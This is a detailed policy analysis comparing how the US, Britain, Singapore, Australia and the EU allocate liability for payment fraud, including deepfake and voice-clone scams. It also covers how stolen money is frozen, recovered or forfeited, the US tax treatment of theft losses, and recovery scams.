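Zelle lets customers of different US banks send each other money within minutes. The Act covers these payments, so customers have the usual rights if a thief uses Zelle to take money from their accounts. Customers who send the money themselves depend on the network's own rules. The CFPB's FAQs confirm that such rules can add to a customer's rights but cannot reduce them.

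Since 2023, Zelle's operator, Early Warning Services, has required banks on the network to refund victims of some impostor scams. The company has said the policy covers scams in which a criminal poses as a bank, a government agency or a company the customer already deals with. The company has not published the full criteria, so a victim cannot easily check whether a bank has applied them correctly.

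Someone who pays after hearing a fake version of her bank's fraud officer may therefore qualify, but a mother who pays after hearing a fake version of her son probably does not, because a relative is in none of those categories. This distinction, which is absent from Britain's rule, makes some sense for a network trying to limit false claims, since a bank can often confirm that it did not call a customer, while a family dispute is harder to check. But it excludes the calls in which a cloned voice has the strongest emotional effect.

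James has also sued Early Warning, accusing it of enabling more than $1 billion in scams. *Early Warning loses bid to toss NY Zelle fraud suit* (Pape, 2026) reports that a New York judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2026. According to Law360's *New York AG's Zelle Fraud Suit May Proceed, Judge Rules*, she alleges that the company allowed fraud to fester on the platform. The ruling lets her try to prove this but does not entitle any customer to a refund.

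### Suing a bank for failing to step in

A customer who made the payments personally can also argue that the bank should have noticed the scam. Jeffrey Maas, a 76-year-old customer of PNC Bank, lost $390,000 in a scam that involved gold coins and a fake bill for antivirus software. According to *Should a bank ever be liable when a customer gets scammed?* (Place, 2026), PNC denies any obligation to intervene, but a state judge has allowed Maas's lawsuit to go forward.

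Other claims have failed at this stage. A Texas man sued Citibank, accusing it of ignoring red flags while scammers took nearly $4 million from his family's trusts in an online romance scam. A federal judge in New York threw out the case, according to Law360's *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit*.

Lawsuits like these may suit someone who has lost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but they are a poor remedy for Del Mastro, whose family lost $5,400, because a lawyer could easily cost more than she might win. Regulation E is better suited to small losses, since a customer can start a claim with a phone call and a bank that breaks the Act may have to pay the customer's legal fees.

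### Should banks pay when they are not at fault?

*Be Wary of Making Banks Liable Without Fault for Scams* (Singleton, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, discusses a recent case under the Act. The case raises the question of whether a bank that did nothing wrong must cover the loss when a scammer tricks a customer into giving him access to the customer's accounts. Singleton argues that consumer protection law should protect people from bad actors, and that it is hard to see a bank as one if it checked the right password and followed the customer's apparent instructions.

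One argument for making banks cover fraud losses, even when they are not at fault, is that they are better able than their customers to prevent them. A bank decides whether a texted code is enough to log in from an unfamiliar device, and it can delay a large payment to a new recipient. It also sees fraud across many accounts, while a customer may encounter a cloned voice only once. Having to cover the losses gives the bank a reason to improve its checks.

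Banks can also spread the loss among their customers. If a bank with a million customers refunded a thousand losses of $4,000, the cost would be $4 per customer. Most people can absorb an extra $4 in fees much more easily than a $4,000 loss. The objections are that careful customers would pay for other people's mistakes, and that banks might close the accounts of customers they consider risky.

The prevention argument is strongest when a thief has gained access to the account. The Act already makes the bank pay without proof of fault when someone steals a card. Treating a tricked customer differently from one whose card was stolen would reward criminals for choosing deception. Singleton's concern about fault therefore applies to liability without fault, a principle that Congress largely accepted in 1978.

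The argument against making banks liable is stronger when customers send the money themselves. The bank then has to question a genuine instruction, and a mother who believes her son is in danger may lie about what the payment is for. Checks strict enough to stop her would also delay people with real emergencies. Vigna (2026) suggests in *$1 billion may just become the cost of online banking* that online fraud may be too big for even the largest US banks to fight. If so, making them liable would mostly redistribute the losses.

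Britain's results suggest that liability can do more than that. But a US rule that covered Zelle but not wires or cash could push fraud onto those routes, as may have happened in Britain.

The strongest reason not to put the whole cost on banks is that other firms could also stop these frauds. The phone company that carried the call and the platform that showed the fake advertisement could have acted before the bank received any payment instruction, but US payment law does not require either to refund the victim.

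## Sharing liability with telecoms firms and platforms

A US bank that refunds a fraud victim may be unable to recover the money from a phone company, even if the phone company's mistake let the criminal in. Michigan First Credit Union found this out when it sued T-Mobile over a SIM-swap scam. The credit union said criminals told T-Mobile that subscribers had lost or damaged their phones, then asked it to activate replacement SIM cards in the criminals' own devices. This gave them access to the subscribers' bank details, which they used to take money. The payments were unauthorised, so the Electronic Fund Transfer Act required Michigan First to refund its customers.

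In July 2024 three federal appeal judges unanimously rejected the credit union's claim, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Sixth Circuit dismisses Michigan First Credit Union’s cellphone scam lawsuit* (2024). Michigan First had asked for indemnification (full repayment from the party at fault) or contribution (a proportionate share of the loss). The Act mentions neither, and the judges concluded that Congress had not implied them, because it wrote the Act to benefit consumers, not financial institutions. Claims under Michigan law failed too. The state's payments statute can make customers pay for their own negligence, which conflicts with the federal Act, and the judges thought a common-law right to repayment would also be inconsistent with it. The customers kept their refunds, but the ruling means the Act gives phone companies no financial reason to prevent SIM swaps.

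A claim against a platform has got further. *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout* (Pape, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge let fraud claims proceed against Meta over advertisements that impersonated a Bank of America executive. The judge found that Meta's AI advertising tools may have helped build the advertisements. This could matter in other cases, because US law generally shields platforms from liability for content that other people create, but not for content they help to create. If criminals had made the advertisements with other software and only paid Meta to show them, the claims would probably have been harder to bring. The decision lets the plaintiffs try to prove their case but does not order Meta to pay anyone.

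Singapore, Australia and the European Union have tried to settle in advance what phone companies and banks must do about scams. Australia and the EU have also set duties for platforms.

### Singapore's fixed order of payment

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on 16 December 2024. It places duties on mobile operators and on the banks and payment firms that issue customers' accounts, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Shared Responsibility Framework for FIs, Telcos, and consumers for phishing scams* (2024).

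Banks must impose a 12-hour cooling-off period after someone activates a digital security token, send real-time alerts, and let customers report fraud and block their accounts at any hour. After a public consultation, the regulators added a duty to monitor accounts for fraud (Goh and Tok, 2024, *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams*). Mobile operators must block text messages from unauthorised senders and filter out known phishing links.

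Under Singapore's shared framework against phishing, the bank pays the whole loss if it breached a duty. If only the mobile operator did, the operator pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the full loss, as Mothership's *S'pore banks & telcos may have to share losses of scams* (2023) reported when the regulators first proposed this "waterfall". Banks come first because they are the gatekeepers for money leaving an account, while mobile operators play a supporting role by carrying the texts that banks use to contact customers, according to The Asian Banker's *MAS and IMDA consult on shared framework against phishing*.

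Because banks are liable before mobile operators, operators have less incentive to block phishing texts. Suppose phishing texts that one operator should have blocked lead to 100 losses of S$20,000 each. If the customers' banks also breached a duty in 60 of those cases, the banks pay for all 60, and the operator pays S$800,000 instead of S$2 million.

The customer does not have to prove a breach. She reports the loss to her bank, which investigates and involves the mobile operator if a text message played a part. If she disagrees with the outcome, she can go to the Financial Industry Disputes Resolution Centre, an independent body that handles complaints against financial firms. The regulators issued the framework as guidelines, so her position is weaker than it would be under a statute. According to a law firm's summary, Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024), the regulators expect firms to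 bear these losses.

IMDA's *Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* (2023), from Singapore's telecoms regulator, proposed the framework only for unauthorised transactions arising from phishing. Charltons Quantum notes that the scam must also have a clear connection to Singapore. If a scammer uses a cloned voice to persuade someone to send money herself, she has authorised the payment, so the framework gives her nothing, even if her bank and mobile operator both broke their duties.

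### Australia's test of reasonable steps

Australians reported at least A$2.03 billion in scam losses in 2024, from 494,732 reports, according to the Australian National Audit Office. In February 2025 Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework Act, which also covers scams in which the victim makes the payment. On 28 May 2026 the government announced that it had designated banks, telecoms firms and key digital platforms as the first regulated sectors (ministers' statement, Australian Treasury, 2026). Australian Treasury's *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework—Regulated Sectors) Designation 2026* (2026) is in force and defines which instant messaging services it covers.

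These firms must take reasonable steps against scams, a standard that Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Developing the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026) places at the centre of the scheme. They must prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams, and most of these obligations start on 31 March 2027. More detailed codes will supplement the general standard, and HSF Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026) describes the two instruments the Treasury has drafted, one for banks and platforms and another for telecoms firms. According to the Australian Treasury's explanatory notes (2026), the draft for banks and platforms would take effect on 31 March 2027 or the day after its registration, whichever is later. If the government registers it late, those firms will have to work from the general standard until it takes effect.

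In Australia, a victim complains to a firm involved and, if that fails, to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), an ombudsman service that already handles disputes with banks. Unlike Singapore, Australia has no fixed order of payment. Platforms and telecoms firms have had to join an approved complaints scheme since 1 September 2026, though the Australian Treasury (2026) also drafted exceptions. AFCA opened membership applications in July (Libatique, 2026, *Scams Prevention Framework applications open for AFCA membership*). In September it reached an agreement with the telecoms ombudsman, which Libatique (2026), in *AFCA-TIO agreement puts cross-sector scam liability in focus*, thinks could change how responsibility for losses is allocated. This matters to a victim whose fraud began on a social network, continued by phone and ended at a bank, who might otherwise have to argue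 with three firms in three places.

The victim still needs a finding that one of the firms failed. She cannot see a platform's records of earlier complaints about an advertisement or a bank's fraud alerts, so her case depends heavily on what AFCA makes firms disclose.

Baker McKenzie's *Australia scams prevention draft code and rules released* (2026) describes a government proposal to get around this for small losses by automatically compensating victims who lost less than A$3,000. The reports from 2024 average about A$4,100 each, but a few very large losses raise an average like that, so the limit might still cover most victims. It would not cover a family that lost as much as the Del Mastros. If the limit is a simple cut-off, a person who lost A$2,900 would be paid automatically, while a person who lost A$3,100 would have to show that somebody was at fault.

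Australia's financial regulator has already secured an A$35 million penalty against a retail bank for failings in scam prevention, according to Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation*. However, a penalty does not itself compensate the bank's customers. Many victims still bear the losses, according to *Australia lags behind on scam victim reimbursement*, an opinion article in Independent Australia.

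### The EU's refund for bank impersonation

The European Union's Payment Services Regulation was not yet law in early December 2026. The Council, which represents the member governments, adopted it on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). A European Parliament committee approved it on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* reports that the regulation will enter into force twenty days after its official publication and apply 21 months later. Its refund right is therefore unlikely to start before late 2028.

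The agreed text of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives consumers a full refund if a criminal posed as their bank and used "communication channels attributed to" it. The consumer must tell the bank without undue delay and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to pay or to explain its refusal and name the bodies that can hear a complaint. It can refuse only if it proves that the consumer committed fraud or was grossly negligent. Before deciding, it must invite the consumer to explain what happened, and it cannot expect evidence the consumer would not reasonably have, such as a recording of the call.

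The requirement about channels could exclude some frauds that use cloned voices. The preamble gives the bank's email address, telephone number, website and mobile app as examples of channels. A customer should qualify if a criminal clones her branch manager's voice and the bank's number appears on her phone. If the call comes from an unknown mobile number, the bank could argue that the criminal copied an employee but used none of its channels.

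This refund does not cover victims of fraudsters who pose as relatives, police officers or investment advisers. The Council's text accepts that deception has blurred the line between authorised and unauthorised payments, but considers a refund for every fraud "disproportionate and financially very costly" and warns that it might make customers less vigilant. Courts had already struggled with the line, and *Authorised Push Payment Fraud*, a 2025 legal article, found that member states interpreted it inconsistently.

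A less prominent rule may help more of these victims. If a bank has objectively justified reasons to suspect that a payment is fraudulent, it must suspend the payment. If it doesn't, the payer bears no loss unless she acted fraudulently, even if she was grossly negligent. The bank has to prove that it followed the rule. The payer does not have to be a consumer, so a company deceived by a fake video call, as Arup was, could also use the rule. But an unusual payment is not enough by itself to justify suspicion. A large first transfer to a stranger might not trigger the duty, while a transfer to an account that other victims had already reported probably would.

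Telecoms firms and platforms also have duties, but the articles that create those duties do not entitle victims to payment for a breach. Telecoms firms must take measures to detect and prevent impersonation fraud, including calls that display a false number. Very large platforms and search engines must ask anyone advertising a regulated financial service for proof of authorisation, and refuse the advertisement if they receive none. A criminal might copy a genuine firm's registration number, and the platform only has to make its best efforts to check it.

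It is unclear whether platforms will have to reimburse banks. Under the provisional agreement, as summarised in the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, platforms that knew about fraudulent content and did not remove it would be liable to banks that had refunded customers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, objected that the deal "sides with Big Banks and Telcos", according to Finextra's *European Council and Parliament reach agreement on new payment services regulation*. But the later Council text does not include this liability in its articles on impersonation refunds and platform duties. Unless another part of the regulation creates it, a bank would need some other legal basis for a claim against a platform.

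The regulation also weakens one existing protection. In its October 2026 judgment on phishing, the Court of Justice of the European Union required banks to refund unauthorised payments first and argue about the customer's gross negligence afterwards. The regulation lets a bank that has good reason to suspect gross negligence investigate for up to 15 business days before it pays, and refuse the refund if the investigation confirms the suspicion.

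### One fake advertisement under three schemes

Suppose criminals use AI to make a video of a well-known financial expert recommending an investment, and a woman sees it in an advertisement on a social network. She leaves her phone number, and a caller using a clone of the expert's voice persuades her to send 20,000 in her local currency through her banking app. The first row of the table shows what she could get back once each scheme applies. The other rows show what she could get back if the criminals finished the fraud differently.

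| How the fraud ends | Singapore | Australia | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caller poses as the expert, and she sends the money | Nothing | Compensation if a bank, telecoms firm or platform failed to take reasonable steps | Nothing, unless her bank had good reason to suspect fraud and let the payment through |
| The caller poses as her bank, using its number, and she sends the money | Nothing | The same | Full refund, unless she was fraudulent or grossly negligent |
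| The caller texts her a link to a fake bank website and uses her login to send the money | Full loss from the bank or mobile operator if either breached a duty, otherwise nothing | The same | Refund by the next business day, or a decision within 15 business days if the bank suspects fraud or gross negligence |

The original version of Singapore's framework would not help a victim who saw a fraudulent advertisement on a platform, received a call and sent the money herself. It does not cover payments that victims make themselves, and it places no duties on the platform. The mobile operator's duties concern text messages, so they would not have stopped the call.

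Australia offers her the widest range of firms to claim against. She could argue that the platform kept running the video after other people had reported it, that the phone company ignored signs of a scam call, and that her bank missed an obvious warning. If only the platform had failed, it would be the firm that should pay, even though it never handled her money. Her loss is far above A$3,000, so she could not use the proposed automatic payment. If all three firms had acted reasonably, she would bear the loss.

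In the EU, the strength of a victim's claim depends largely on whom the caller pretended to be. The same woman would have a strong claim for the same loss if the criminals had used her bank's name and number, but her claim is doubtful because they used an expert's voice. The platform should have asked the advertiser for proof of authorisation, but its failure to do so would not by itself entitle her to a refund. Her best argument would be that her bank had grounds to suspect the payment and let it through.

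None of the three schemes is designed to compensate the impersonated expert. The EU text may help indirectly, because a bank that learns a fraud began with online content must report that content to the service hosting it. A deceived payer's refund claim could therefore get the fake video reported before the expert has heard of it. The advertising check would not help David Amron, because a lipedema cream is not a financial service.

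### Paying for fault or refunding automatically

Singapore and Australia use duty-based liability, in which a firm pays if it failed to do something it was required to do. Britain comes closer to automatic refunds, since its banks split the cost of most qualifying claims without proof of fault.

The argument for duty-based liability is that it can hold liable the firm best placed to stop a fraud. A platform that removes one fake advertisement may protect everyone who would have seen it, while banks have to catch each resulting payment separately. Under Britain's rule, the platform can keep the advertising fee and pay nothing towards the refunds. Making it pay when it ignores a complaint would give it a reason to act sooner.

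The drawback is that victims get nothing when every firm has done its job and the criminal still succeeds. Two customers in Singapore could lose the same amount to the same phishing text. If one customer's bank failed to send an alert, she would get all her money back, while a customer whose bank and mobile operator had met all their duties would get nothing, even if he had been no more careless. Better fakes are likely to put more people in his position, because a convincing voice can deceive customers even when their bank and phone company have followed every rule.

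Singapore's list of duties is easy to check, which should make claims quicker to settle, but a bank that has completed the list gains little under the framework by doing more. Australia's requirement to take reasonable steps can change as criminals find new methods, so a platform that could not have recognised a synthetic video in 2024 might have no excuse in 2027. This flexibility also creates uncertainty, because a firm can dispute what was reasonable, and a company with lawyers can sustain that dispute for longer than an individual customer can.

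Moving the burden of proof to firms would remove much of this disadvantage, because they hold the records. The EU does this when a bank fails to suspend a suspicious payment. Singapore's investigation also starts with the bank, though the bank is then the first to judge its own conduct.

Automatic refunds spare victims a dispute over what each firm did, but the victim's own conduct can still be disputed. The consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigns for stronger refund rights, complains in *Time to tackle payment fraud at a systemic level* (2025) that under existing EU rules, banks refuse refunds almost systematically when they consider a customer grossly negligent. British firms, by contrast, rarely refuse claims on that ground. Both systems use the term "gross negligence", so the difference is probably due in large part to how regulators define and enforce it. The new EU text asks banks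 to consider how novel and complex the fraud was, which should favour victims of a good voice clone, and encourages the European Banking Authority to issue guidelines.

Cost is a better reason for refusing general refunds than the EU's fear that they would make customers careless, since Britain has seen little sign of such carelessness so far. The cost argument is stronger still if platforms and telecoms firms contribute nothing.

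The two approaches can work together if the bank refunds the victim first and then recovers the money from whichever firm failed. The victim would not have to wait while companies argue, and the platform or phone company would still have a reason to prevent the fraud. Lawmakers have to create the right of recovery expressly because, as the Michigan First case shows, a court may refuse to infer one. A bank would also need access to the other firm's records to prove its claim, and small banks might struggle to cover refunds during a long dispute. But a bank is much better able to deal with these difficulties than a person who has just lost her savings.

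Payout data cannot yet show which approach serves victims better. No victims have been paid under the new Australian and EU schemes because the main duties have not started. Singapore's framework is nearly two years old, and the most useful figure from it would be the share of claims in which every firm had met its duties, because those customers got nothing under the waterfall but would have received money under an automatic refund.

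## Freezing and returning stolen money

When a bank refunds a fraud victim from its own funds, the criminal usually keeps the stolen money. Recovering that money would spare the bank the loss and can help victims who have no right to a refund, such as most Americans who sent the money themselves. Recovery is possible only while the money is somewhere a bank or the police can freeze it.

### Where the money goes

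The payment usually goes to a mule account, which is held by someone other than the fraudster. The Hong Kong government says most fraud cases there involve one. In *Hong Kong police arrest 71 over stooge accounts*, Ma describes a two-week crackdown that covered 69 cases and more than HK$214 million in losses. In the largest case, a senior director of a multinational sent HK$134 million to criminals posing as the chief executive.

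Some people whose accounts receive stolen money are victims too. In March 2025 an older home buyer in Missouri received an email, apparently from a title company, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million. The FBI learned that the owner of the receiving account had fallen for a different scam and a criminal had told them to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

Larger groups use many accounts. In November 2026 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing three men of using deepfakes of chief executives and lawyers to take about US$129 million (A$190 million) from companies. Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026) lists accounts in the United States, Spain, Portugal, Greece, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and China. The group then allegedly converted the money into cryptocurrency.

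Stolen money becomes harder to recover each time it moves to another account. While it is in the first account, that account's bank can freeze it. Once it moves, someone has to trace it and persuade another bank, often in another country, to freeze it. No bank can reverse a cryptocurrency payment, although police can sometimes freeze a wallet.

Criminals therefore try to delay the victim's first conversation with anyone who might see through the story. One of the accused men allegedly kept a script for persuading victims not to talk to their colleagues. Deborah Del Mastro's caller kept her on the line, which had much the same effect.

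The move into cryptocurrency is a particular problem for AI-related fraud. The FBI counted $893 million in AI-related losses in 2025. Cryptocurrency was involved in $659 million (74%) of those losses according to one FBI table and $742 million (83%) according to another. Some of that money probably passed through a bank on its way to a crypto exchange, which would have left a brief chance to stop it.

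### The Financial Fraud Kill Chain

The FBI's main tool for catching money in transit is the Financial Fraud Kill Chain, which the Recovery Asset Team at its Internet Crime Complaint Center runs. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* explains how it works for payments to US accounts:

1. The victim calls the bank that sent the money and asks for a recall, which is a request to the receiving bank to hold and return it. The victim also asks for a "hold harmless" letter, in which the sending bank promises to cover the receiving bank if returning the money turns out to be a mistake.
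2. The victim files a complaint at ic3.gov with full details of the transaction, including the banking information.
3. If the case meets the team's criteria, the team sends the details to its contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze on the account.
4. When the bank replies, the team informs the relevant FBI field office. If the money has already gone to another account, the team can ask that bank for a freeze as well.

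For payments abroad, the team works with the Treasury's financial-intelligence unit, the FBI's overseas offices and foreign police. Older FBI guidance limited this international process to wires of at least $50,000, sent within the previous 72 hours, for which the bank had already issued a recall.

The FBI asks the receiving bank to freeze the money, and its request seems to carry more weight than a victim's. In August 2025, a group of home buyers wired more than $449,000 to a criminal posing as their attorneys. They told their own bank, and their real attorneys tried to contact the receiving bank without success. After the buyers filed a complaint, the FBI contacted the receiving bank, which confirmed that it had the full amount on hold.

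A freeze can also protect the next victim. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account that had received the Missouri buyer's money. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the wire, and the city's bank issued a recall.

### Why 58% overstates a victim's chances

The FBI reports a 58% success rate for the Kill Chain in 2025, meaning banks froze 58% of the money in Kill Chain cases. The rate does not measure how many victims got their money back.

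| Group, 2025 | Cases | Money lost | Money frozen through the Kill Chain | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic Kill Chain cases | 3,574 | $833m | $507m | 61% |
| International Kill Chain cases | 326 | $331m | $172m | 52% |
| All Kill Chain cases | 3,900 | $1,164m | $679m | 58% |
| Kill Chain cases with victims aged 60 or over | 642 | $65m | $33m | 50% |
| All complaints to the FBI | 1,008,597 | $20,877m | $679m | 3.3% |
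| All complaints from people aged 60 or over | 201,266 | $7,748m | $33m | 0.4% |

For every 1,000 complaints, the team started about four Kill Chain cases. Those cases were unusually good candidates for recovery because banks could still trace the payments and victims had supplied the right details. They were also larger, averaging about $298,000, compared with about $20,700 for all complaints. The FBI tells victims to file whatever the amount, but a family that has lost $5,400 cannot assume that its odds are 58%. Del Mastro's payments would have been especially hard to catch because she sent them for cash collection, so there may have been no receiving account to freeze.

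The 3.3% figure is too pessimistic for someone who reports a bank transfer within hours. Its denominator includes gift cards, cash, cryptocurrency and losses that victims discovered months later. The figure also leaves out money that banks recalled without the FBI's help. A success rate broken down by the hours between payment and report would be much more useful to a victim than either figure.

The Singapore Police Force publishes a figure for scam losses "recovered", but a footnote explains that this means money police have frozen in the accounts and wallets of scammers or mules, not money returned to victims. In the first half of 2025 that amount was S$56.7 million of the S$456.4 million lost, or 12%. Britain's recovery rate of 16% on qualifying claims is not much higher. Both figures cover a much wider range of cases than the Kill Chain's 58% and are probably closer to what an ordinary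 victim can expect.

### Two fake video calls

The theft from Arup in Hong Kong and a smaller one in Singapore a year later both relied on a supposed chief financial officer, a confidential deal and a video call with fake executives.

The Arup worker received the first message in mid-January 2024 and made 15 transfers to five accounts over a week, according to the South China Morning Post. The criminals had recorded the call in advance, so the worker never interacted with the fake executives. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reports that police learned of the fraud on 29 January, after all HK$200 million had gone.

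The Standard reports that the worker contacted head office about a week after the transfers, while Fortune (2024) reports that a week passed between the criminals' first contact with the worker and the start of the company's inquiry. On either account, the criminals probably had several days to move the earliest payments.

There is no public record of any money being recovered. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, describes the case without naming Arup and says only that the investigation was continuing. Saunders Law's *Who Is Liable In A Workplace Deepfake Fraud Incident?* reports that police had announced no arrests almost two years after the fraud. Police may have frozen some of the money without announcing it.

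The Singapore case moved much faster. On 24 March 2025 a criminal contacted the finance director of a multinational on WhatsApp, and a supposed lawyer had him sign a non-disclosure agreement. He joined a fake Zoom call the next day and sent more than US$499,000 to a local account on 26 March. The criminals moved about US$494,000 of it to Hong Kong. When they asked for another US$1.4 million on 27 March, he became suspicious and alerted his bank, HSBC, which immediately notified the police. Hong Kong police held the US$494,000 on 28 March, and Singapore police seized the rest.

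That account comes from the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025), whose title gives the amount in Singapore dollars. Despite the word "recover", the statement describes the money as withheld and seized, and does not confirm that the company had received any of it, though the company may well have got it back later.

Two other frauds on Singapore companies, neither of which police described as a deepfake, help to show what made the difference.

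| Fraud | Money sent | Discovery or report | Outcome that police announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, fake video call | HK$200m (about US$25.6m) over a week in January 2024 | Reported on 29 January | No recovery announced |
| Finance director, fake video call | US$499,000 on 26 March 2025 | Reported to the bank on 27 March | Full amount frozen by 28 March |
| Commodity trader, fake supplier email | US$6.6m on 29 April 2026 | Reported on 30 April | Full amount recovered from Oman |
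| Chief executive, fake chairman on WhatsApp | US$36.3m from 13 to 17 April 2026 | Found after a check with the real chairman | US$9.7m seized locally |

The commodity trader's case, described in the Singapore Police Force's *International Cooperation Leads To The Recovery Of Over Usd 6.6 Million* (2026), is the best evidence that a large sum can be recovered from abroad. Police in Dubai put their Singapore colleagues in touch with the authorities in Oman through FRONTIER+, a network of national anti-scam centres. Singapore police also used INTERPOL's rapid channel for stopping payments to recover more than S$300,000 from the United Arab Emirates in 2025.

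In the fake-chairman case, Fintech News Singapore reports that about US$26.5 million had gone to Hong Kong before police seized the rest. Six months later, IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO Into Transferring* (2026) still described full recovery as challenging.

Both full freezes followed a report within about a day of the payment, which is consistent with the view that speed helps. But four cases are too few to isolate its effect. The finance director and the commodity trader each made a single payment, while Arup's worker made 15, which gave police more trails to follow. Police also have more reason to publicise successes than failures. The finance director was also lucky, because the criminals exposed themselves by asking for more money a day after he paid. If they had stopped at US$499,000, he might have kept his promise of secrecy for weeks.

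### When the bank loses the time

A victim who reports quickly can still lose money because someone else delays. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank not liable for scam losses* (2026) describes a New Zealand bank customer, whom it calls Tabitha, who took a call in August 2025 from someone claiming to work in her bank's fraud team. She installed remote-access software, and payments of NZ$3,000 and NZ$891 went from her account to an international money transfer service. At the caller's direction, she also left her cards in her letterbox and revealed her PINs, and the thieves spent another NZ$2,304.

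The ombudsman found that the bank did not have to cover these losses. Tabitha had not taken reasonable care of her cards. The evidence suggested that she had authorised the transfers, by making them herself or by knowingly letting the caller make them, and nothing about them should have made the bank suspicious.

After Tabitha reported the scam, her bank emailed the wrong financial institution and took five days to contact the right one. The NZ$891 was still in the scammer's account when she made her report. The bank acknowledged that it might have recovered that payment. It offered to reimburse her for it and compensate her for stress and inconvenience, and she accepted.

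The result implies that a bank must handle recovery competently even if it is not to blame for the fraud. The remedy is limited, however, as NZ$891 was only about 14% of what Tabitha lost. To make this argument, a victim must find out how much money was in the receiving account when the fraud was reported. An ombudsman established that for Tabitha, but a customer without one would probably have to rely on the bank's figure.

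### Courts and forfeited assets

After money is frozen, someone still has to establish who owns it. In Hong Kong, a victim can ask the courts to hand over what is left in the mule's account. The law firm BCLP describes a case in which the court froze the defendants' assets and ordered the banks to disclose information. The victim then sued, the defendants did not respond, and the court entered judgment and made a vesting order, which transfers the rights to the money in the account. Hogan Lovells' *Three in a row* describes similar proceedings by a company called Hypertec, after an email fraud led it to pay US$1.36 million and US$250,000 into two accounts. This route suits a company with lawyers and a large balance to claim, but it would make little sense for a family trying to recover a few thousand dollars.

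In the United States, the government can seize the proceeds of a crime through forfeiture, as federal prosecutors sought to do with $6.7 million in the Oregon case. The Justice Department can then return forfeited money to victims through remission. Victims must petition for it, document their losses and show that nobody has already repaid them. If there isn't enough to repay everyone in full, victims normally share the money in proportion to their losses. For example, if police find $200,000 in an account that received $1 million from several victims, each would get back 20 cents on the dollar.

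Remission works best when a solvent company has to pay. In 2017 Western Union, the money-transfer firm, forfeited $586 million after admitting that it had failed to stop fraudsters from using its network. The Justice Department began paying victims in March 2020, and the first group of about 109,000 recovered all of their approved losses. Some had waited more than a decade, because the repayment program covered frauds since 2004.

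Restitution is an order for a convicted criminal to repay victims. Federal judges must generally order it in full for fraud, even if the offender cannot pay. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that offenders owed $110 billion in federal restitution at the end of the 2016 financial year, and that prosecutors considered $100 billion of it uncollectible. Restitution also depends on a conviction. The three men in the $129 million deepfake case were still awaiting extradition in November 2026, so the Missouri hospital system that allegedly lost $4.8 million to them will probably wait years for any order. In a case like Arup's, where police have announced no arrests, a court cannot order restitution until someone is convicted.

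### Tax relief depends on the motive

Under US tax law, an investor deceived by a fake celebrity can generally deduct the loss, but a parent who pays a fake kidnapper generally cannot. Before 2018, individuals could deduct many personal theft losses. Congress then limited the deduction for personal losses mainly to those from declared disasters, and made that limit permanent in 2025. Victims can still deduct losses from transactions they entered into for profit.

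In a memorandum released in March 2025, IRS lawyers applied these rules to five hypothetical scams. They concluded that the victim of a fake investment could deduct the loss, as could two people who lost money from their investment accounts when criminals deceived them with a bogus warning or phishing email. A romance-scam victim and a person who paid a ransom for a supposedly kidnapped relative could not, because neither had expected to profit. The memorandum is not binding precedent, but it is a good guide to how the IRS interprets the law.

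Suppose two single people under 65 each withdraw $30,000 from a retirement account and send it to a criminal. One thinks the money is an investment, and the other thinks it will free a kidnapped son. If each pays tax at 22%, both owe $6,600 on the withdrawal. The investor can deduct the theft but must give up the standard deduction of about $16,000 in 2026. If she has no other deductions to itemise, she reduces her taxable income by only about $14,000 and saves about $3,100. The parent gets no deduction and owes the full $6,600.

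The distinction reflects the tax system's general practice of allowing deductions for the costs of earning income but not for personal spending. As relief for victims it is perverse, because it favours people who lost money seeking a profit over those who paid because they feared for a child. Even investors have to wait if there is a reasonable prospect of getting the money back, so a long dispute over a frozen account can also delay the tax relief.

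### Recovery scams

Because recovering stolen money is slow and uncertain, criminals can exploit victims by promising to do it faster. The FBI counted 10,516 complaints about recovery scams involving cryptocurrency in 2025, with $1.4 billion in losses. The fraudsters often pose as law firms or government officials. ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams* notes that some impersonated staff of the FBI's complaint centre.

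The FBI warns in a footnote that the $1.4 billion may include losses from the earlier scams that led victims to seek help, a qualification that ASIS International omits. The figure therefore does not measure how much people paid to recovery scammers. The average is about $133,000 per complaint, more than twice the average for all cryptocurrency complaints, which suggests that the earlier losses make up much of the total. The number of complaints is more useful, though it leaves out anyone who did not report the second fraud.

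A genuine recovery service has to be easy to tell apart from these offers, and the clearest difference should be the fee. A public service can promise never to charge and never to ask for cryptocurrency, passwords or remote access to a computer. Private firms are harder to judge because an honest lawyer may ask for payment in advance. US rules ban recovery services that sell by telephone from charging until seven business days after the customer has received the recovered money, but they exempt licensed attorneys. A victim who wants a lawyer should therefore check the name against the official register and call the number listed there.

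The service must also be honest about the odds of recovery. Staff have to explain that a bank may have frozen only part of the money and that a court may take years to release it, even though a recovery scammer can promise success. They should state separately how much the bank has frozen and how much the victim has got back.

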